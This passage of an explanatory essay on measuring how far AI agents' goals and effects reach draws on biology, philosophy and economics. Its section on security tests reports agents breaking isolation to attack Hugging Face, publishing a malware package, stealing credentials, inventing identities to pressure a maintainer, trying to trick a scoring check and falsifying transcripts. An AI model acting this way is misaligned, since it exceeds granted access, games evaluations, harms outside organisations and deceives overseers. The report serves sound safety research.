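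The expected realised reach is 39 organisations, but this average is misleading because the reach is usually about 12 and, in three cases out of ten, about 102. The agent's aim and action are the same in each case. The difference depends entirely on a decision by people the agent may know nothing about.

Withdrawing the faulty version prevents new installations but does not recall the misdated invoices that some of these organisations have already sent.

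### What deployed agents do

Public tool registries give some evidence that agents' potential reach is growing. Stein examined 177,436 MCP tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. He sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a web browser, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and almost all of these let the agent act. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

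These figures measure the availability of tools, not their use. Stein had download counts for only about a fifth of the servers, and he counted each download as one use of every tool on the server, though an agent may use only one tool out of twenty. The registries also exclude tools that companies build for themselves, which may include those with access to the most sensitive systems. Most of the public tools (67%) are for software development and other computing work.

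Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of whole sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to measure how long Claude worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

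The growth did not jump when Anthropic released new models, so the company thinks part of it came from users giving the agent harder work and trusting it more. New users automatically approved every action in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used the tool for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. According to a later Anthropic study, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Most of that time is probably made up of short stretches of work, with the user choosing the next step after each one.

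The second set was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, single uses of a tool by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% as having a person involved in some way. Anthropic found, however, that Claude often saw human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

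Claude judged 0.8% of the calls in the sample, about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These calls are probably not spread evenly across agents, since an agent that only edits code may make none and one that answers customers may make hundreds. If they were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of making at least one. The 0.8% figure also covers only individual calls, and a hundred small edits, each easy to undo, can together leave a database that nobody knows how to restore.

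Anthropic could not link its customers' calls into sessions, so it could not follow an action to its effects or count the hand-offs in between. It also could not always tell whether an action was real. Some agents ordered cryptocurrency trades, but Anthropic does not know whether the trades were executed, and it suspects that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. A person at the customer's company may have reviewed an action after it left Anthropic's view. The sample includes only agents that run on Claude and over-represents those that make many calls. Records like these show what an agent asked its tools to do, but measuring realised reach also requires records from the systems that received the requests.

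### Break-ins during security tests

Agents reached much further in three sets of security tests that became public in the summer of 2026. To measure the models' full abilities, developers and evaluators had turned off some safeguards used in public products. The results are therefore evidence of how far agents can reach, but only weak evidence of how often they reach that far in ordinary use.

The largest incident was the July break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym and intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 took part in the attack. Whether to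 attribute the attack's reach to a single agent or to all 700 is a separate question.

OpenAI, unlike METR, investigated the extent of the damage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's findings. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including login details for a security monitoring tool. In total, the agents reached at least two companies and two customers of other companies.

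The number of people affected could have been far higher. Developers download models and software from Hugging Face, so a harmful change to a popular one could have reached everyone who installed it in a single hand-off. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets, and the company's checks found its published software clean. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) points out that the agents may still have had the access to make such a change. The full extent of an intruder's access is harder to establish than the changes it made, which investigators can often identify.

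Judged by their official permissions, the agents had almost no potential reach outside the test. Their realised reach was much greater because they obtained access that nobody had given them. Estimating potential reach from a list of permissions assumes that the permissions hold, so the estimate can be too low for an agent that is good at finding security flaws. A second estimate could include everything the agent could reach by acquiring further access, but listing all of that would require already knowing about every flaw.

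Hugging Face reversed much of the damage by replacing the stolen credentials and rebuilding the affected machines. But nobody can undo the copying of a private repository. Because copying leaves the original unchanged, an analyst who counts only altered systems would miss it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's announcement, the company reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Four of the runs affected one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

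In the remaining run, the effects spread through software installation. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, believing the registry was part of a simulation. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained the company's login details and used them to enter more of its systems. When it published the package, the model did not know the company existed.

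Operators and affected organisations can each miss what the other has noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the intrusions. Hugging Face, by contrast, had detected an intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Even a dedicated search can miss cases. Anthropic's first review of transcripts overlooked a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company found later.

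Agents may also alter the records. METR found signs that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out others. Counts of realised reach based only on an agent's own transcripts are therefore best treated as minimums.

The UK's AI Security Institute found a third set of cases in its own tests, where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by one agent, so the total exaggerates how widespread the behaviour was.

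In that effort, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, which stopped the attempt at the first hand-off and kept the agent's realised reach small. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. Realised reach therefore depends on the defences an agent meets as well as on the agent. The same behaviour aimed at a less careful project could have affected everyone who used that project.

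Some effects also outlasted the runs that caused them. One agent left public messages and working accounts for other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

### A narrow aim with wide effects

METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had a small goal, despite the size of the attack. Each agent had to break into a test program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof of success. Some tasks were impossible because of errors in the test. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without doing the work. However, they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it.

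The agents already had the answers, although early news reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal them. They did not find a way to trick the scoring program in the period METR studied. They didn't need one, because OpenAI had not included the check they were worried about.

METR based its account of the agents' aims on about 1,300 transcripts, which included their chains of thought. It relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and it describes these readers as often unreliable. A written chain of thought may also leave out an agent's real reasons. Other evidence supports METR's account, however. Forlini reports OpenAI's finding that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%. If the agents had wanted access to other companies for its own sake, agents with easy tasks should have been just as interested. Activity against Hugging Face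 also fell sharply on 12 July, by which time the break-in had produced little that would help with the scoring, though many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time.

The agents' aims extended a little beyond their own tasks. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the rest. Others joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Even so, they were working towards a passing mark, within a few days, for agents taking the same test. The attack reached several organisations because the agents thought useful information might be stored there.

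The other two sets of tests fit the same pattern. Anthropic found no sign that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI concluded that its agents were trying to complete the task they had been given. In both cases, investigators are still unsure how far the models believed they were in a simulation. If a model mistakes a real company for part of an exercise, it is not aiming at the effects on that company.

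### A distant aim with small effects

A capable model with excellent memory but only one weak tool could probably plan for a distant outcome and still change almost nothing.

Some agents run for a long time but have little effect and no long-term goal. One group of tool calls in Anthropic's sample came from agents that regularly checked whether a computer system was working. These calls scored 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Such an agent might run for years, but at each check its goal is only that the system is working at that moment.

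Suppose instead that a forestry agency asks an agent to plan a wood that will still be healthy in 2120, and gives it read-only access to climate records and one file to write in. The agent's realised reach is that one file on one machine, and anyone can undo its edits. By every measure of reach, it ranks no higher than the agent that corrected a date on a laptop, although the outcome it may be working towards is about a century away.

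An agent that cared only about the document would probably also respond to a new rainfall forecast for 2100, because reviewers expect a planting plan to use the forecast. A stricter test would make the agent choose between improving the document and helping the wood survive. The agent gets a limited computing budget and learns that a reviewer will score its plan tomorrow, mainly for clarity. It can spend the budget improving the text or checking a calculation of how many seedlings will survive. The reviewer will never see the calculation. Researchers tell some copies of the agent that the survival of the wood depends on the calculation, and others that the agency has already verified it.

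An agent that wants only a good score should improve the text in both cases. If the copies in the first group spend more of their budget on the calculation, the distant outcome is affecting their behaviour, partly at the expense of the nearby one. They might also do this because training has given them a habit of careful checking, so the researchers would have to repeat the test with a calculation that matters only next week. A stronger effect in the short-term version would suggest that the agent discounts the distant outcome.

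The test works only if the agent believes that nobody will score the calculation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist. An agent in the forestry test could also wrongly expect someone to score the hidden calculation, spend its budget on it, and so appear to care about the year 2120.

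## Which agent is being measured: a model, a copy or a group

The forestry test treats each copy of the agent as a separate agent, since it gives the copies different information and compares what they do. Someone else could treat all the copies as one agent because they run on the same weights. Every measure of goal scope requires this choice, which can change the result by a factor of thousands.

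Suppose a shop answers its customers through a language model called Robin. A customer asks for a refund and comes back four times before the money arrives nine days later. Each visit starts a new instance, which reads the saved conversation, replies and closes after about five minutes. Together, the instances in this conversation pursue the refund for nine days. The model's weights contain no record of the refund. Robin has been running for two years, longer than any refund takes, and handles 300 customers at once.

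An analyst who wants to say how long "the agent" kept its goal has at least six candidates.

| Candidate | What makes it one thing | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | One set of numbers, with copies on many machines | When nobody has a copy left |
| Instance | One running copy with its own context | When the session closes |
| Conversation thread | One saved history, which different instances continue | When someone deletes the history |
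| Persona | A name and character that many instances keep up | When the developer changes the prompt or the training |
| Model with its scaffold | A model plus particular tools, notes and instructions | When the operator shuts the system down |
| Group of instances | Messages, shared files or a program that hands out work | When the members stop adjusting to one another |

The measures in earlier sections already involve a choice of which agent to measure. A probe reads what the weights compute over one piece of text. METR's time horizon describes a model together with its scaffold. The figure of about 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack counts instances.

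### What a user is talking to

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a user talks to a thread, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which lets him discuss what it seems to want without first deciding whether it has a mind.

Chalmers rejects the idea that the user is talking to a piece of hardware. According to the description of the podcast *When we talk to AI, what are we talking to?*, companies run today's models on distributed cloud infrastructure, so there is no single machine. He also rejects the abstract model, which would be an odd conversation partner because the same weights may be helping one person sell a house and another negotiate the price down. An online shopping basket is a more familiar virtual entity. It remains the same basket even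 when it is stored on different computers at different times.

Chalmers gave Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture* on this subject, and the announcement mentions parallels with the television series *Severance*. In the series, office workers have an operation that separates their memories of work from their memories of home, so one body supports two streams of memory, much as one set of weights supports many threads.

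Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that this account concentrates on the mechanics of the conversation and leaves out phenomenology, or what it is like, if anything, to be the interlocutor. That would be a serious gap in a theory of AI welfare, but it matters less for goal scope, because on Levin's definition a thermostat has a goal whether or not it experiences anything.

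The thread is a good unit for a chatbot because it carries the user's request from one session to the next, but it suits larger projects less well. The translation of Bun went through many separate contexts, connected by files that belonged to no conversation. Users can also copy a thread halfway through and continue both versions, which creates two agents with the same past and possibly the same goal. Similarly, Levin notes that cutting an early embryo in half produces two normal bodies.

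In *The Pando Problem* (2025), AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit warns against applying human notions of the individual to AI. Pando is a grove of aspens in Utah whose tens of thousands of trunks grow from one root system, so it can be counted as one tree or as a forest. A person's body, memory and aims normally stay together, so we don't have to ask which of them performed an action. Researchers assume a similar unity when they describe an AI system as trying to preserve its goals. But an instance that saved a copy of its weights would preserve the model and not its own conversation, while one that left detailed notes for a different model would preserve the conversation and not the model.

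Researchers cannot settle which agent they are measuring by asking the system what it is. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) proves that no finite physical system can fully determine by its own measurements what function it computes, and that no part of a system can fully determine this for another part. The proof also applies to people, and it allows for roughly correct answers. Researchers should therefore treat an agent's description of itself as a hypothesis to test from outside.

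### Selves inside selves

Levin defines a self as any set of parts that works towards a particular goal state, so one body can contain many selves. A swarm, the animals in it, their organs, their cells and the molecular networks inside the cells each have their own cone. These selves overlap, and they cooperate or compete depending on the circumstances. Levin does not assume that any one level is the real one, and he wants experimenters to find the set points at each level and the distances over which each level measures and acts.

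Pezzulo and Levin apply this to counting. An embryo contains a huge number of cells, but people call it one thing because the cells are aligned, meaning that together they have memories and preferences that none has alone. *Multiscale integration*, an article on the boundaries of cognitive systems, describes an organism as a nested set of Markov blankets and holds that the relevant boundary depends on what the researcher is investigating. On this view, the thread is the natural choice for studying whether a customer gets her refund, but a study of whether Robin favours the shop over its customers would need the persona.

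A larger unit doesn't always have larger goals. Pezzulo and Levin note that nesting is only one way to describe the statistics of a system and does not necessarily lead to wider agency. They also note that cones can fragment or become incompatible. Suppose the shop has one blue kettle left and 20 customers ask for it at once. Each instance of Robin promises it to its own customer. Every instance has done what it set out to do, but the persona as a whole has promised 19 kettles that the shop doesn't have.

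Levin has since used the comparison of cones to propose that a system is alive to the degree that its cone is larger than those of its parts. A rock only does what its particles already do, such as fall, but a salamander's tissue maintains the length of a leg, which is far beyond the ability of any one cell. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, he denies that there is any line between living and non-living things. He compares such lines to the legal age of adulthood, which courts need even though nothing special happens on an eighteenth birthday. He also told Thought Economics that he dislikes the distinction between living and non-living things.

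Other researchers' definitions of life also vary gradually. In *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025), including Levin, collected definitions from 68 experts and had three language models rate how far each pair agreed. The definitions did not divide cleanly into camps. This is evidence about opinions, however, and the difference between living and nonliving things could still be sharp.

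The comparison gives a usable rule for AI, whatever one thinks about the word "alive". A group counts as a further agent if it can pursue a larger goal than any of its members can. To apply the rule, people must agree on what the parts are. If the parts of a chatbot are its attention heads, none of them has an obvious goal, so the chatbot easily meets the test. But if one of the parts is a scheduling program that already plans a year ahead, the chatbot may have a smaller cone than that program.

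### Information that a group carries forward

David Krakauer, Nils Bertschinger and colleagues look for individuals without asking about goals at all. In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2020), they define an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its own past into its future. An analyst draws a provisional boundary, calls everything inside it the system and everything outside it the environment, and calculates three quantities in bits:

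- how much the system's present state reveals about its next state
- how much it reveals once the state of the environment is already known
- how much the environment reveals about the system's next state once the system's present state is known.

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish three forms of individuality, organismal, colonial and driven, each corresponding to a high value of a different measure. An organism carries most of what it needs within itself, a colony depends on continual interaction with its surroundings, and the surroundings largely determine a driven individual, such as a whirlpool.

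A small example shows how this could separate a group from a collection. Two AI instances each keep a note containing a random yes or no. If each leaves its note alone, each instance carries 1 bit forward and the pair carries 2. If they instead swap notes at every step, an instance's next note depends entirely on the other instance's present note and not on its own, so each carries 0 bits forward by itself. The pair still carries 2, so the boundary is better drawn around the pair.

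To apply this to real agents, an analyst would have to decide what belongs to an agent's state (its context, files or accounts) and how long a step lasts. She would also need many runs that turn out differently. If every run uses the same weights, for example, the weights have zero entropy across runs and so carry zero bits forward, however durable they are. Comparing runs on different models would change that figure without any change to the weights themselves.

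An analyst also couldn't try every boundary. Ten instances can form 1,023 different groups, counting single instances as groups, and the 64 that worked on Bun at the same time can form more than 18 billion billion. She would have to begin with likely groups, such as the instances that share a file. Instances with the same instructions can also appear to predict each other's behaviour without any contact, so she would have to subtract whatever the instructions explain.

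Even a perfect calculation would only locate a system's boundary, without showing whether the system has goals. The two instances that swap notes have no goal in doing so, and a locked archive carries a lot of information into the future without pursuing anything.

### A thousand two-hour tasks

Suppose a city wants a list of all its street trees and gives each of 1,000 instances one street. Listing the trees on each street would take a person two hours. If each instance is counted separately, the longest task any agent completed is two hours, but the group's work adds up to 2,000 hours, or about one working year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks.

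Whether "one working year" describes any agent's goal depends on how the instances relate to one another. If each instance lists the trees on its own street and stops, there are 1,000 two-hour goals. If one instance crashes, its street is left blank and the other 999 carry on. METR likewise treats a thousand separate maths problems as one short task done many times.

If the instances notice the blank street and one of them fills it in, something in the system is working towards a complete list, and the sum then starts to measure a goal. But it measures only the amount of work behind the goal, not how far ahead the goal reaches, since a thousand instances working side by side might finish a year's work in a morning.

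The city's scaffold may also contain a short program that finds blank streets and reassigns them. The list would then be complete every time, although no instance ever considered the list as a whole. The goal belongs to the instances and the program together, but most of it is in the program, which has a set point (no blank streets) like a thermostat.

### Testing for a goal of the group

Biologists find the goals of tissues by disturbing them, and the same approach could work on groups of AI agents.

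One way to disturb a group is to cut communication between its members. Levin's account of cancer as a loss of contact between cells also predicts that restoring contact can reverse the change. He cites experiments in which researchers changed cells' voltage and so prevented human cancer genes from causing tumours. In the street tree example, if nobody assigns the streets, each instance has to choose one. Instances that can communicate can cover all 1,000 streets. If they can't communicate and choose at random, they will cover about 632 on average, because many will choose the same street. The difference of 368 streets measures what communication contributed. If they all reason alike and choose the first street on the map, they will cover only that street.

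Copies of one model may therefore agree easily without contact and still divide up work badly, so agreement is weak evidence that they form a group. It is stronger evidence in embryos. When experimenters interfere with the signals that distinguish left from right, a whole region of tissue takes a side at random, and all of its cells take the same one. Researchers could run a comparable test on models by finding a choice that isolated instances make either way with equal probability, such as between two file formats. Twenty independent instances would all choose the same format about once in 500,000 trials. If a connected group did so regularly, its members would be deciding together. However, many groups could decide together without having any lasting goal.

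Removing members of a group tests whether the rest make up for the loss. Pezzulo and Levin give an example from newts, whose kidney tubules are normally eight to ten cells around. When researchers produce newts with larger cells, fewer cells build the same tubule, and at the extreme a single cell bends round to form it. If researchers removed 100 of the 1,000 tree-listing instances and the instances were separate agents, 100 streets would stay blank. If the remaining instances completed 60 of those streets, the group would have compensated for 60% of the loss. To compensate fully, each remaining instance would have to work for about 2 hours and 13 minutes instead of two hours.

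The most demanding test is to change a quantity that no member of the group tracks. When a surgeon grafts a salamander's tail onto its side, the tail slowly turns into a leg. The cells at the tip become fingers even though nothing is wrong there, because the tail is out of place only in relation to the whole body. Researchers could imitate this by giving a group of instances a shared spending limit, letting each see only its own costs and the latest message from two neighbours, and then adding a large charge to one instance's account. If distant instances cut their combined spending by about as much as the charge, the group is regulating a total that none of its members can see.

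In the 2025 paper *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Christoph Riedl had groups of language-model agents guess numbers that were supposed to add up to a hidden total. The agents could not communicate, and they learned only whether the group's sum was too high or too low. This is hard for similar agents because they may all make the same correction. If the sum of ten agents' guesses is 10 too low and each agent raises its guess by 10, the new sum is 90 too high.

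Riedl used information theory to check whether the agents' guesses depended on one another in ways that single agents could not explain. In groups with no special instructions, the guesses depended on one another over time but showed little alignment towards the target. Giving each agent a persona made the members differ in stable ways. When Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do, their differences complemented each other in ways that served the shared goal. A few lines of prompt therefore turned a collection of agents into something closer to a group agent. The target still came from the experimenter, and its scope was a short game. Replacing the target or removing two players in the middle of a game would show how firmly such a group keeps its goal.

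Compensation also doesn't show whose goal caused it. When a city closes a bridge, drivers find other routes, and the number of people who cross the river may recover within days, although every driver only wants to get home. To rule out individual goals as the explanation, researchers would have to make members give something up for the shared outcome. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack took risks for the others, which is evidence of this kind, but a general habit of helpfulness could also explain it. A proper test would check whether members make the same sacrifice for agents outside the group.

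The group being measured can include people as well as AI instances. In the translation of Bun, it included Sumner, who corrected the instances when they drifted. A removal test that left him in place would have attributed stability to the instances that was partly due to him.

Groups of language-model agents are easier to study than tissue in one respect, because their members write to each other in ordinary language. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) argues that this lets people inspect a collective even though each member is complex. The paper considers agents that have lasting memory, share tools they can extend, and can act without a prompt. Reading the messages should reveal any aim that the members discuss, but it may miss an aim that only the group has, just as a biologist who could read every signal in one cell at the tip of the grafted tail would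 find no plan for a finger.

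## How far the goals of people and institutions reach

Levin's figure of decades for how far ahead humans anticipate was only an illustration. Psychologists, economists and historians have relevant evidence, but their figures measure different things. Some measure planning depth, which researchers also measured in the chess networks. Others record a stated aim, which is what people say they are working towards, or a commitment, which people would lose something by abandoning. Others record a result, which is what happened, whether or not anyone aimed at it. The figures also differ in how much of the reach depends on writing, law and help from other people.

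### Counting the moves people consider

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) estimates people's planning depth in a game similar to noughts and crosses. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, so nobody can work it out completely.

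An observer can't see how far ahead a player is thinking, so the researchers wrote a program that chooses moves roughly as a person might and fitted it to each player's choices. The program scores a position by counting certain patterns of pieces. It explores the most promising moves first, drops those that look poor, and sometimes overlooks a pattern. The researchers took a player's planning depth to be the length of the line of best play for both sides that the fitted program found.

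The best match was a depth of 4 to 6 half-moves, which is two or three moves by each player. At 20 seconds per half-move, six take two minutes.

The fitted program predicted 41% of held-out moves, far more than chance. It also tended to consider the squares that players looked at. Players' planning depth rose by about one half-move over five sessions in the laboratory, and by slightly less over 100 games among 1,000 users of a mobile app. Players with 20 seconds per move looked about 0.5 half-moves further ahead than those with 5 seconds but played no better, apparently because they overlooked more patterns.

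The figure of 4 to 6 may be too high. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that players probably plan the later moves only loosely, and that their program often kept searching after its decision was settled. The estimates fell when they added a rule that stopped the search earlier, but the effect of practice remained. People new to a game may not search this way at all. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* contrasts a model of newcomers with an expert model that searches about five half-moves deep.

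Chess researchers disagreed for decades about whether experts look further ahead than other players. De Groot, whose work began the field, found hardly any difference. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) gave players much more complex positions and found that skill made a large difference. Strong masters' search depth, search speed and number of positions considered were sometimes ten times as high as in earlier studies. Russek et al. (2025) report that players think longer about a move when further calculation is worth more. A shallow search in an easy position is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead a player can look, and the same is true of an AI agent that saves computation.

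One way around this is to set problems that require planning to a known depth. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people trace a path through a grid on their phones to collect gems, without passing through the same point twice. Going to the nearest gem each time solves some of the problems, but in others it leads to a dead end, and the player has to plan the route to as many as eight gems in advance. A researcher would still have to correct for problems solved by lucky guesses.

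People also stop considering some sequences of actions for reasons unrelated to distance. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had people plan a series of moves that each brought a gain or a loss. According to *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, the task had six states with two possible actions in each, and people had to plan 2 to 8 actions, giving 4 to 256 possible sequences. People stopped considering a sequence as soon as it reached a large loss, even when this was a very bad strategy.

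Suppose one route brings a loss of 100 and then two gains of 90, for a total of 80, while another brings 20 at each of three steps, for a total of 60. Someone who stops considering the first route when they see the loss takes the second and seems able to plan only one step ahead. Yet the same person might follow a series of small gains to the eighth step. To measure how far ahead someone can plan, an observer therefore has to vary the gains and losses along each route as well as its length.

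All these figures measure depths that people reached in their heads, but much of a chess master's play does not come from her own search. In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) examined 76,562 games from 2008 to measure how long players followed known opening sequences. They estimate that a master has memorised about 100,000 opening moves. They call this knowledge "compiled search", because many people spent decades working out what one player can now learn fairly easily. A master's tenth move may rest on analysis far deeper than any she could do at the board, and that depth depends almost entirely on other people and on books.

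### Discount rates and why they vary so much

Economists measure discount rates per year, so these rates are closer to a measure of goal scope than half-moves, which have no fixed length in time. *Individual Discount Rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2021) collected 927 estimates from 56 studies, nearly all of them experiments. The mean was 80% a year and the median 37%. The lowest was −40%, which means preferring a smaller reward later to a larger one now, and the highest was 1,370%.

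They think the mean is too high because researchers tend not to report negative discount rates, which look like mistakes. A very high rate may be just as mistaken, but it looks less absurd and gets published. Their preferred correction lowers the mean to 33%, and other methods give between 15% and 28%. They also point out a weakness in the correction. Many experiments always make the later sum larger, so no participant could show a negative rate, and this alone could produce a pattern similar to selective reporting.

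A discount rate of 33% a year corresponds to an effective horizon of about three years, and 80% to about 15 months, using the same conversion as for language models earlier. Taken literally, a 33% rate means that a person would need about $5,200 in thirty years to give up $1 today, and hardly anybody with that rate would save for retirement.

Estimates of people's discount rates differ partly because studies use different methods. Matousek and colleagues found higher rates in laboratory experiments than in field experiments, and higher rates among students than in broader groups. People were also less patient about health than about money. Whether the rewards were real or hypothetical made no systematic difference.

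The wording of a question can matter more than any of these. Researchers asked people how much money in thirty years would be as good as $100 today, and the median answer was $10,000, which implies a discount rate of about 17% a year. When they asked how much money today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median answer was $50, which implies about 2% a year. The first question gives an effective horizon of six years, and the second gives one of more than forty.

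Uncertainty also affects the answers. In another experiment, 82% of people preferred 100 Dutch florins immediately to 110 in a month. When the researchers offered a 50% chance of each sum instead, only 39% preferred the earlier one. Since the delay was the same, much of the apparent impatience was probably a preference for the option that seemed certain. Borrowing and investing complicate the answers further, because a person who can do either could take whichever sum is worth more at the bank's interest rate and spend it when she likes.

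Most of these figures come from stated preferences, but the economists John Warner and Saul Pleeter studied an actual choice with large stakes. As the US military shrank in the early 1990s, it offered more than 60,000 people who were leaving either a lump sum or yearly payments. Somebody of one rank with nine years' service could take $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for 18 years. For most of them, the yearly payments were better unless they discounted the future by more than about 17.5% a year, at a time when interest rates were 7%. Over half of the officers and over 90% of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum. If impatience was the only reason, the horizon of those who took it was under six years. But some may have had debts to pay, and the yearly payments were not protected against inflation.

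Collins shows in *Exponential discounting anomalies* that published estimates of discount rates imply more patience when studies use longer delays, but that this relationship disappears when studies with delays of a year or less are excluded. Horizons calculated from waits of a few weeks are therefore likely to be too short for decisions about decades.

One explanation is present bias, an extra weight on whatever happens immediately. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, estimate that any delay multiplies the value of money by 0.938 and of other rewards by 0.750, on top of ordinary discounting. Suppose an unpleasant job takes 8 units of effort and brings a benefit of 10 a month later. On the day, a person with the 0.750 multiplier counts the effort in full and the benefit as 7.5, so she puts the job off. A week earlier, both were in the future and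 counted as 6 and 7.5, so she sincerely planned to do it. A survey would have recorded only her plan, which reached further into the future than her behaviour did.

### Planning a life

Some researchers ask people directly how far ahead they plan instead of calculating it. Interviewers for the US Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances ask households which period matters most when they plan their saving and spending. Households can choose the next few months, the next year, the next few years, the next five to ten years, or longer than ten years. All five answers are represented, but only a minority of households choose longer than ten years.

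This is a stated aim, and it covers only money. It cannot confirm Levin's figure of decades, because someone who plans twelve years ahead gives the same answer as someone who plans for their great-grandchildren. Households also name the period that matters most to them, which may be much shorter than the longest they consider. A couple with a 30-year mortgage could truthfully choose the next few months if they were worried about the next payment.

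Everyday thoughts seem to stay even closer to the present. In 2011 the psychologist Arnaud D'Argembeau and two colleagues asked volunteers to record their thoughts about the future during an ordinary day. The volunteers reported about 60 on average, most of them about the fairly near future. This count measures what people pay attention to, which is not the same as their goals. Someone may think about dinner twenty times and her pension once, but make a larger financial decision because of the thought about her pension.

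Commitments such as mortgages and pensions reach as far as Levin's decades, but they depend heavily on other people. A court can make a borrower keep paying long after he has stopped thinking about the house, and an employer can start a pension that the worker never considered. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea showed this in 2001 at a large American company that began enrolling new staff in its retirement plan automatically. Although staff could opt out, participation was 86%, compared with 49% among those hired shortly before the change, who could have joined with a phone call. The new staff probably didn't care more about the 2030s than colleagues hired a year earlier. Someone who inferred goal scope from the savings alone would credit the worker with an aim that belonged mostly to the scheme's designers.

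A typical adult's longest aim plausibly reaches decades ahead, and a good deal of evidence supports this, but the aims of an ordinary week are much shorter. The longest aim is the fairer comparison with Levin's cone. Even so, a survey of a few thousand households could easily miss unusual people like the campaigner for stable food prices in 2080. A measurement of the human range should include people like her as well as the median household, and report them separately.

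### When an institution has a goal of its own

Many of the longest-term human goals belong to institutions. The earlier tests for groups of AI agents also apply to them, but institutions have constitutions and minutes too, so philosophers can ask what a group's goal is when its members disagree. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that any agent must represent how the world is, have motivations about how it should be, and be able to act on both. Unlike a crowd on a beach, which does none of these as a group, a company with a board, accounts and a budget can do all three.

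They also argue that such a group's attitudes cannot simply be the majority view of its members on each question. Suppose the three members of a town council must decide whether the sea will rise by a metre by 2100, whether a metre would flood the town, and whether to build a wall. They agree that the town should build the wall only if the first two answers are both yes.

| | Will the sea rise a metre? | Would a metre flood the town? | Build the wall? |
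|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brown | Yes | No | No |
| Clark | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each member's views are consistent, the majority votes are inconsistent, and would put the council on record as believing that the town will flood and refusing to protect it. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always avoid this kind of inconsistency if it meets a few modest conditions, such as treating all members alike and deciding every question by the same method. The council could vote only on the two factual questions and accept whatever follows, but it would then build a wall that two of its three members oppose.

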